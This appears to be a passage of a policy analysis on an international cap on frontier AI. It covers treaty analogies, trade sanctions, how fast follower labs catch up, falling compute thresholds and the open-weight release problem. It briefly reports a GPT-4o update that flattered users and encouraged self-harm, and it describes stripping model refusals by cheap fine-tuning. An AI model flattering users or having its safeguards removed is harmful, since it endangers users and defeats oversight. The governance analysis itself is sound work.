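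The campaign group EIA (2025) notes that the members' own reviews after the discovery found a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions. Scientists detected the breach because the chemical escaped into air they were already sampling for other reasons, and finding the source still took six or seven years. In the earlier repeated-game example, ten actors could sustain restraint only if they reacted to a breach within about five years.

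### Which conditions does AI share?

AI most resembles the ozone case in its concentrated supply. A few companies made most CFCs, and even fewer, such as ASML, control some stages of advanced chip production. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which includes people who worked on Scher and colleagues' draft, says three companies dominate the market for the memory these chips need. Members of an AI agreement could deny chips to outsiders, much as members of the ozone treaty did with CFCs. But unlike DuPont, which had a substitute for CFCs to sell, chip suppliers have no obvious product to replace the lost sales.

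Users, too, would have a harder time finding good substitutes. A refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, and AI below the cap could still do many valuable jobs, so members would keep some of the commercial benefits. But a government that wants the world's most capable system, for military power or faster research, couldn't get the same advantage from a weaker one.

Trade bans put the most pressure on outsiders that want to export. South Korea needed foreign customers for its electronics, and an AI company in a country outside the cap would also want them, because foreign sales help pay for training. But a state programme may have nothing to export. If it used a forbidden system to improve the state's weapons or economy, a ban on its AI services would barely affect it, and members would need a wider embargo.

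A wider embargo is also less effective against an actor that expects to gain a lot from AI. In the ten-actor example, the trade ban persuades the last outsider to join as long as it loses no more than 11 by holding back. If it expected to lose 20 by giving up a lead in AI, it would get 0 by joining and 9 by staying out. To persuade it, the ban would have to make it lose more than 18, twice the original loss, and an embargo that severe would probably hurt the members more as well.

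Customs officers could check whether a car air conditioner contained CFCs, but they could not find traces of CFCs in electronics that had only been cleaned with them. AI products mostly resemble the electronics, because a drug, a chip design or a piece of software might be the work of a forbidden system without carrying any sign of it. AI training also releases nothing into the atmosphere that a monitoring station in another country could identify. Inspectors can look for large clusters and their electricity use, but these are better evidence of where computing takes place than of what a developer is training.

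Every new batch of foam needed newly made CFCs, so closing a factory cut the supply. But once one group has trained an AI model, others can copy its weights cheaply, and a trade ban does not stop the copying after the weights have spread.

Delay could also do more harm with AI. Several years of hidden CFC-11 production somewhat delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but the damage stopped growing once production fell. If a single AI system above the ceiling could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a penalty that arrived years later would be useless, so trade measures would have to change an outsider's decision before it reached the ceiling.

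### Clubs, certification and shared compute

The general model for such measures is the climate club. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that countries agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from countries that don't join. In his fifteen-region model, the only stable coalitions without penalties cut emissions very little. A small tariff created a large, stable club when the carbon price was low, but at $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in.

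Nordhaus chose a flat tariff partly because it is simple, since nobody has to work out how much carbon went into a particular shirt or car. An AI club with a flat tariff would likewise not need to know which products a forbidden system had helped to make. But a cap that requires a leading state to abandon its most powerful technology is more like a high carbon price than a low one, and small tariffs would be unlikely to persuade that state to accept it. They might still influence a smaller country deciding whether to host developers who wanted to leave a member state.

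*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) is the most developed adaptation of these methods to AI. It proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, instead of individual companies or models, by checking whether their rules and enforcement met agreed minimum standards. Other countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. The approach draws on existing bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering.

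Certification could require countries to enforce both kinds of trade restriction. A country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would then risk losing its own certificate, and with it access to every other member's market. This would address the weakness in the ten-actor example, where each member gains a little by lifting the ban. It would work only if the organisation were willing to withdraw certification from an important member.

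Certification moves inspection from the border to the producing country, where officials can visit data centres and read company records. It does not fully solve the problem of invisible inputs, because a designer in a certified country could use an AI service from an uncertified country and export the result under its own name. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so certification would not show whether a government had a military project above the ceiling.

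The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests a narrower ban on AI services developed in non-member countries. Its main purpose would be to stop companies there from undercutting members' companies by skipping safety measures and monitoring. This undercutting is the AI version of leakage, so members' own companies would probably support the ban. Without it, firms in countries that were considering joining would have a reason to lobby against membership. The ban would hurt a commercial laboratory that depended on foreign subscribers. But individual users could evade it more easily than refrigerator importers could evade a trade ban, for example by buying through an intermediary or connecting through another country.

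The same team proposes rewarding members with shared compute. Members could use the coalition's supervised clusters for socially beneficial applications, and richer members would give lower-income ones technical assistance and help with the cost of taking part. The founding members, including the United States and China, would pay for much of the early monitoring, when there would be the most outsiders to watch. Otherwise, small countries might stay out because these costs are large relative to their economies.

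Shared compute has an advantage over a grant for a new factory because the coalition can withdraw access if a member breaks the rules. The value of shared compute could also be large by the standards of the ozone treaty, since all the money agreed for the Multilateral Fund from 1991 to 1999 was only slightly more than MIRI's estimate of the cost of one training run of 10^27 FLOP. But access would appeal most to countries with few chips of their own, which are seldom the ones closest to the ceiling. Access could also help those countries catch up by giving their researchers experience with large systems. A state that already has enough chips would want something else, perhaps a security guarantee or a share of the profits from permitted AI.

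### Trade law and the cost of sanctions

International trade law generally forbids members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to ban imports or to treat one member's goods worse than another's. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans may have broken both rules. The law allows exceptions, such as to protect health or conserve natural resources, but no tribunal decided whether these covered the bans, because no country complained. By 1997 few countries remained outside the treaty, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals.

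An AI cap might meet more resistance if a large economy stayed out, because that country would have both a reason to complain and the means to retaliate. WTO rules for services are separate from those for goods, but they also require equal treatment and allow exceptions, including some for national security. The cap's members could try to justify a ban on a holdout's AI services on national security grounds, but a flat tariff on all its goods would be harder to defend. Nordhaus accepted that climate clubs would require changes to trade law. In practice, the law may matter less than the prospect of retaliation, because the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019 and a government can now stall an unwelcome ruling by appealing it.

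Barrett also argues that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders. Some countries may contribute to a problem but have no interest in solving it, and forcing them to pay for a solution would be unfair. In the ozone treaty, compensation for developing countries helped meet this objection. Governments that doubt superintelligence is dangerous would raise the same objection to an AI cap, as would poor countries that have no advanced AI but would pay more for services if the cap raised prices. Compensation could satisfy the poor countries much more easily than the governments that doubt the danger.

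How much trade sanctions cost the countries that impose them depends mostly on which country they exclude. Excluding a small country from the members' markets would cost that country a great deal but each member little. Excluding the United States or China would disrupt supply chains everywhere, and many members would depend on the excluded country for chips, manufactured goods or military protection. A few might leave the cap to keep that trade. In the ten-actor example, if the outsider's trade were worth 12 to each of the nine members, a ban would reduce each member's payoff from 11 to −1, leaving it worse off than with no cap.

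## How soon would others reach the ceiling if the leaders stopped?

Sanctions and payments take time to change a government's mind, and the members of a cap would have only until the next developer caught up. By most measurements in 2026, the best Chinese and open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. If the leading companies stopped, their followers would probably slow down too, because they learn from the leaders, but nobody has measured by how much. By a rough calculation, the followers would take between four and twenty-one months to reach the level at which the leaders stopped.

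American companies already treat the time others would need to catch up as a limit on how far they can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's argument that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

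### Who is close behind?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, the top models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4. Meta, also an American company, was close behind. Its Muse Spark, released in April, scored 155.1, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. A cap in American law would bind Meta along with the leaders.

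The main foreign followers are Chinese. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) lists Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (maker of the GLM models), DeepSeek and Alibaba. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a Kimi model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, according to Epoch AI, while the leading American ones are closed. Comparisons of China with the United States and of open models with closed ones therefore largely cover the same companies.

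There is less evidence on other countries, and it is older. Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about the same on Epoch's index as a Claude model from October 2024. That put it at least six months behind at the time.

How soon others would reach the ceiling depends on who joins the cap. If the United States stopped alone, the Chinese companies would reach it first. If China also joined and enforced the cap, the first to reach it would be developers who are further behind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and all NATO members have signed, which would cover every developer named so far, and that the remaining states have much less ability to build frontier AI. Nobody has measured how far behind those states are, so the figures below describe the case where the Chinese companies stay outside the cap.

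### How researchers measured the gaps

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI compared open and closed models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

The result depends on what "not significantly better" means. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This is a generous rule, and the gap grew to six months when they required the open model to have the higher score outright.

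Epoch also measured the gap in points and found an average of eight, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to eleven. It compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same gap can therefore be four months or more than eight, depending on how one converts points into time. An earlier Epoch comparison, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months and about seven points.

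Emberson's comparison of American and Chinese models treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. On this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The longest gap was for GPT-4, released in March 2023, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. The seven-month average is longer than Epoch's four-month figure for open models mainly because the two comparisons use different rules and periods, so the difference does not show that Chinese companies trail other open developers. Emberson's data end around December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In Epoch's later scores, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, is slightly ahead of o3.

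Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one dangerous ability, attacking computer systems, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks. Some tasks needed only a technical background, while others would normally require ten years' experience in the field. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

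AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a Claude model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than another Claude model released seven months before it, which was not at the cyber frontier even at release. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it ran fewer network tests. In its internal tests for most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind.

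CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber attacks, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It estimated each model's ability from which questions the model got right and how hard they were, giving the five subjects equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

| Comparison | Gap | When a follower counts as level |
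|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on the strict rule | Ahead in at least 5% of recalculations, or higher score outright |
| Epoch AI, China and the United States, since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Within one index point |
| AISI, open and closed models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | Similar success on the tasks |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | Similar estimated ability across five subjects |

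Results from the second half of 2026 are mixed. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the top American models in one set of coding tests, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates of an American lead of six to twelve months. The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in July on a list by the testing firm Artificial Analysis but had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the two institutes, found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber attacks.

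In early October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the best Chinese model 3% behind the US on the LiveBench benchmark, down from about 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one. It also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis had changed its scoring in the preceding weeks, which accounts for part of the difference.

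### What a benchmark gap does not show

Followers appear closer to the leaders on public tests than on private ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched models two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it matched models eight months older. In CAISI's results, it scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A model may do better on public tests because its developers tuned it to them or because its training data contained the questions.

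In CAISI's overall scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro received 800 and GPT-5.5 received 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's four months could be closer to eight. The same analysis also gives a reason private tests may overstate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

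Converting a gap in scores into a gap in time also requires knowing how fast the leaders improve. The LiveBench scores behind the 3% figure were 81.1 and 83.4, a gap of 2.3 points. The follower would be about a month behind if the leaders gained two points a month, but more than a year behind if they gained two points a year.

All the time gaps measure how long ago a leader had the ability that a follower has now, but a cap depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. These two periods can differ after a sudden advance. In April 2026 two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its four-to-seven-month figure does not predict when open models will match those two models.

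The gap also varies with the ability tested. In Epoch AI's test of assembling furniture from photographs, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, open models were about seven months behind. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. If they stopped work, rivals would have to match those models too, so the real lead is probably longer than the lead measured from public models.

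### Why a fixed compute threshold loses force

Under a fixed limit on training compute, ability still rises as training methods improve, and Finke adds that better data has the same effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log r years. Published estimates of r range from about 3 to 60.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs 10^25 | Time until it needs 10^24 |
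|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Scaling MIRI's cost estimates gives about $100 million and 10,000 H100 chips for a four-month run of 10^26 FLOP, and about $1 million and 100 chips for a four-month run of 10^24 FLOP. At the sixfold rate, an ability that only a large company can afford today would be within reach of a small start-up in under three years, and the start-up's cluster would be much harder to find. Even if every chip is in a monitored facility, Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as more actors become able to breach the limit.

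The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. This estimate includes improvements in initial training but misses most of what developers now gain from further training afterwards.

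Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the range of 16 to 60, which is an estimate of how many times less compute developers need each year to reproduce an ability that somebody has already achieved. A developer that is catching up can copy methods that worked, skip those that failed and train on a stronger model's answers. Estimates of around sixfold lie between this range and the lower figure.

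In Epoch's data, the rate at which the compute needed for a given score falls depends heavily on which models are compared. GPT-4, released in early 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 passed its score in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10^24, a fall of about 2.8-fold a year. But DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 with nearly equal scores, and Grok 3 used almost ninety times as much compute. No general advance in methods could explain such a difference in a month. Some developers use compute much more efficiently than others, so a rate calculated from the most efficient models will be much higher than one based on typical models. Some of Epoch's compute figures are also rough estimates.

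Under a cap, the catch-up rate is the better guide to when followers will reach a level the leaders have already attained. The slower rates are more relevant to progress beyond that level, where followers would have nobody to copy. If the 60-fold rate is right, the members would have to cut the compute threshold tenfold about every seven months to keep the permitted capability constant.

Under normal competition, the leaders keep their advantage even as methods become more efficient. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that better methods let more actors reach a given ability, which it calls the access effect, and let actors that already had it go further with the same compute, which it calls the performance effect. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous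 ones, and have some time to prepare before others follow.

A cap removes the performance effect for its members but leaves the access effect for everyone else. Suppose a leader trains with 10^27 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and both use equally good methods. As long as both keep improving, the leader retains its hundredfold advantage in compute. If the leader stops, the follower can match its last model without buying more chips after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, 2.6 years at the sixfold rate and 1.1 years at the sixtyfold rate. Buying more chips would shorten these times.

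### Would followers keep their pace?

Followers read the leaders' publications, hire their staff, and learn from each new release that something is possible, which saves them from spending money on ideas that lead nowhere. Some of this help would survive a halt, because followers would already know that everything up to the ceiling can be done and would have whatever the leaders had published about how to do it. They would lack the leaders' help only for capabilities above the ceiling.

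Hiring could help followers more after a halt, because researchers whose employers had to stop frontier work might move to a country where they could continue. No study has measured how much of the followers' progress depends on such moves.

The most debated form of help is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The answers are more useful if they include the stronger model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result.

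*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared two ways of teaching mathematics to an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult school competition after learning by trial and error, and 73% after learning from about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with DeepSeek's own large model. A follower can therefore gain a lot by learning from a stronger model, although this experiment involved a small model and both models belonged to the same company.

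American companies and agencies say that Chinese developers have done the same with American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September the FBI and two other US security agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted abilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times. Several of China's leading laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The accusers compete with these laboratories or work for a rival government. Even if Anthropic's count is right, it does not show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

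Kimi K3 came close to the leading models in public rankings but did much worse at cyber attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, which means training on another model's answers, as a possible explanation. A distilled model may be weak wherever the original model refused to answer, and American models often refuse to help with attacks. Tuning to public tests would produce a similar pattern, so the evidence for distillation is weak.

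Events in late 2026 came closer to testing how much the followers depend on the leaders. The United States tightened its rules on renting chips in other Asian countries to Chinese companies, and American developers improved their defences against distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and DeepSeek reportedly had trouble because American models now hide their reasoning. The article suggests that the gap, previously three to six months, could grow to about nine.

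This is a forecast. Even if followers made no progress, the gap would grow by only one month each month, so a six-month gap in September could not reach nine months before December. The restrictions on distillation and chips also took effect at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to any slowdown.

The followers kept their own resources under the restrictions. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst credits their gains to growing expertise and to researchers' skill in adapting models to Chinese hardware. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. It expects developers to prefer Western chips for several more years, but thinks they could train on Chinese chips at extra cost. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of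 1.12 million advanced chips in China that Epoch could not trace to a particular company. If each were equivalent to one H100, a tenth of them could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about four months.

A halt would not automatically end distillation either. Existing models would stay in use under Scher and colleagues' draft, and as long as the leaders sold access to them, followers could keep training on their outputs until they caught up. To slow the followers, members would have to hide the models' reasoning, check who their customers were or stop selling access to their best systems abroad, which would cost them some of the income that makes a cap tolerable.

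### From gap to arrival time

If followers kept their current pace, they would reach the leaders' final level in four to seven months, which is how far behind they are on the Epoch and AISI figures. If their pace halved when the leaders stopped, they would take twice as long, and if it fell to a third, three times as long.

| Followers' pace after the leaders stop | Four-month gap | Seven-month gap |
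|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half | 8 months | 14 months |
| One-third | 12 months | 21 months |

The table is an illustration because it combines measured gaps with assumed slowdowns. The assumptions cover the range from followers that need no help to followers that get most of their progress from the leaders. The pace could fall below one-third if chip controls also tighten, or be faster if a holdout state spends heavily or hires the leaders' staff.

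Epoch's scores allow a rough forward-looking check on the times in the table. The best open-weight model scored 142.2 in May 2025 and 151.6 in April 2026, a rise of 9.4 points in almost eleven months. GPT-5.5 Pro was then another 7.8 points ahead. Open models would need about nine months to reach it at the same pace, and about twenty-seven at a third of that pace. The times in the table may therefore be somewhat too short, especially if the gap is wider than it looks, as private tests suggest. But the scores are uncertain enough that the true figure could also be close to four months.

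These times start on the day the leaders stop and assume the ceiling is the level the leaders have reached by then. If the ceiling were higher and the leaders stopped short of it, followers would take longer to reach it. If the leaders continued up to the higher ceiling, followers would still arrive one gap later, and they would have a stronger model to learn from on the way.

A state that begins without a large data centre also has to build one. According to Finke, the fastest completed frontier data centre took around four months to build, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre would take twelve months. Construction can overlap with research, so it may add less than this to the total time.

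Once one follower reached the ceiling, others would probably reach it soon after. In April 2026, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all released models that scored between 149.9 and 151.6 on Epoch's index, a difference well within its margin of error. Persuading one of these companies to stop might delay the first follower by only a few weeks.

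## What do open-weight models do to a cap?

Followers working on their own would need roughly four to twenty-one months to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. If a developer publishes the weights of a model at that level, anyone with enough chips can have it within a day. Nobody can recall the copies, and others can keep improving them. A cap therefore can't practically be lower than the level of models already published, and it needs a lower limit for publishing models than for building them.

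### What publication changes

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

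People who run their own copy of a model can switch off the developer's filters. They can also remove its trained refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on new examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that did this with ten examples for less than twenty cents. The model was closed, but OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, so closed models can have the same weakness. Although a company can stop selling that service, it has no way to prevent people from fine-tuning weights they already have.

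Removing a model's refusals exposes abilities it already had. Inspectors checking compliance with a cap would therefore need to measure what the model can do once it no longer refuses anything. They would also need to know how much new ability other people could add to it.

### How much ability can others add?

The clearest recent evidence is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to its model card, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training.

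| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| CyberGym (finding known security flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks on real flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |

Z.ai adds that the model's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. Most of these scores are the company's own, and it doesn't say what the extra training cost. Z.ai also had the staff and data that produced the original model, so an amateur could not expect the same gains. A rival company might achieve them, because it could download GLM-5.2 and skip the most expensive stage of training. That stage used 27 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, for an earlier model in the series, according to the technical report *GLM-5* (2026).

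Companies already build on each other's published models. Composer 2, a model from the American coding tool Cursor, is based on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV.

More computation at run time also improves a model's results without further training. On another cyber test in Z.ai's model card, with 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 when it had two hours for each task and 130 when it had six. GLM-5.2 went from 29 to 39. Tools can also fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe a model whose developers had kept a dangerous subject out of its training data, but which could still answer questions on the subject when testers gave it a textbook or a scientific paper. They conclude that researchers don't yet understand how much such additions can raise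 the ability of open models.

Scher and colleagues set a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. Based on scaled versions of MIRI's estimates, reaching that limit would cost about $100,000 and take 16 H100 chips 73 days. Scher and colleagues' draft lets people keep that many chips outside monitored sites, so a small group could reach the limit in that time and exceed it by continuing to train. GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit in the memory of ten H100s, although training the model would take more memory than running it.

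### How low can the ceiling be?

The best open-weight model scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. If governments then agreed on a ceiling of 145, a model above it would already be on computers worldwide. GLM-5.3 alone had 410,000 downloads in one month. Governments could reduce the model's use by stopping cloud companies from offering it, but they could not collect the private copies.

A compute threshold can be lower than this, because it applies only to new training runs. Scher and colleagues' main limit would make it illegal to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training run, but people could keep using the model.

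The ceiling also has to leave room for what people can add to a published model. If later modification could add 5 points, a cap agreed in April 2026 would need a ceiling above 156.6, and the release limit for future models would have to be at least 5 points below that ceiling.

The longer a cap lasts, the larger the gap needed between the release limit and the ceiling, because methods of modification improve while the published copies remain available. Suppose modification adds 4 points at first and 2 more each year, and the ceiling is 170. A two-year cap could allow the release of models scoring up to 162. A ten-year cap could allow only 146, which is less than the best open model has already scored. On these assumptions, somebody could push that model over the ceiling after about seven years. Nobody has measured the real rates, and the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose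 might slow the improvement.

Publication also increases the number of actors who might cross the ceiling. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance of crossing it in a year, the chance of at least one doing so would be just under 10%. If publication gave a thousand groups an independent 0.1% chance each, that chance would be about 63%. The extra groups add this risk only if they can reach the ceiling, so the distance between the release limit and the ceiling matters more than the number of downloads.

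### Publishers, modifiers and internet collectives

People who call the "open-source community" a threat to a cap often lump together three groups that governments would have to deal with differently.

The companies that publish the strongest open-weight models are the easiest to control. Most are Chinese, though some American companies, such as OpenAI, publish open models alongside their closed ones. Their home governments can forbid them to publish a model. A breach would also be obvious, whereas a developer can try to hide a training run. But by the time anyone noticed the breach, nobody could recall the copies, so governments would have to approve models before release. They would also have to protect closed models above the release limit from theft, because a thief could publish them.

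Amateurs and small groups who modify these models are much harder to control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, who run models unmodified, from skilled developers, professional teams and a few actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download. Casper and colleagues report that this has been done to thousands of open text models. Governments can press hosting websites to remove these models, but people can upload them elsewhere.

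Most people who modify open-weight models still can't do much with the largest ones, which need expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the danger from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Under a cap, these would include companies and governments in countries that have not joined.

Collectives that train models across the internet don't need a published model. Their machines are connected by ordinary internet links, which are much slower than the connections between chips in a data centre, so they need methods that send much less data. *Agora* (2026) describes a system meant to let thousands of consumer devices train a model together, with anyone free to join. The system cuts the data passed between stages of the model about a hundredfold. In tests on a model with a billion parameters, training tolerated tenfold differences between machines,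 but it deteriorated when fewer than about 85% of them took part in combining the results.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes joint training in which the full weights never exist in one place. It also reviews earlier joint training efforts. In one, volunteers took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken a standard eight-chip machine more than three months. Another public run reached 7.5 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026), published in March, reports a model with 72 billion parameters, trained by participants who could join without permission. The paper says this was substantially larger than any earlier run over globally distributed computers, and that the model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in data centres.

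The next table compares Covenant-72B with models from leading companies. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The figure for Covenant-72B assumes 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, so it is only a rough estimate.

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | about 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 |
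| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 35 |
| Grok 3 | about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | almost 600 |

Grok 3 dates from early 2025, and leading training runs have probably grown since. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, still finds that decentralised training has had its most promising results with models of a few billion parameters, and it lists communication delays between distant sites as an obstacle.

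Suppose a collective of 10,000 volunteers each had a device a tenth as powerful as an H100, and slow connections didn't delay training. They could match DeepSeek-R1's training compute in 47 days, but would need eleven years to match Grok 3's. Collectives are therefore unlikely to be the first to reach a ceiling near the frontier. They matter more for a cap meant to last many years, because better methods will reduce the compute they need and they can start from published weights. No single government controls a collective with members in many countries.

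### The American dispute of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit advanced models for government review before release. On 4 August the White House explained the scheme to American AI companies, but press reports differ on which open-weight models are exempt. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, said officials had described Chinese open-weight models as exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which drew on American press reports, said the exemption covered American open-weight models, and that the government might review exempt models later if their abilities improved sharply.

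Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and both could be right if the exemption covered all open-weight models. The tests would then apply only to models that their developers could withdraw after release. A cap would need to prioritize testing open-weight models, since testing before release matters most when nobody can undo the release. Even without an exemption, voluntary American tests would have had little influence on Chinese companies.

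The technology industry had campaigned against restrictions. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies dated 24 July and published on Microsoft's website, argued that open models increase competition and let customers control their own data. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release, but said prohibition was the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Google and OpenAI. Anthropic had not signed when Axios published *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

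Commercial interests explain some of these positions. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and that many signatories want to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which compete with theirs on price. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

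Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July sharpened the dispute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models and of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a general ban. According to the newsletter *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not put the companies on its export blacklist by mid-October. The newsletter instead describes procurement bans and technical defences against distillation. In November officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

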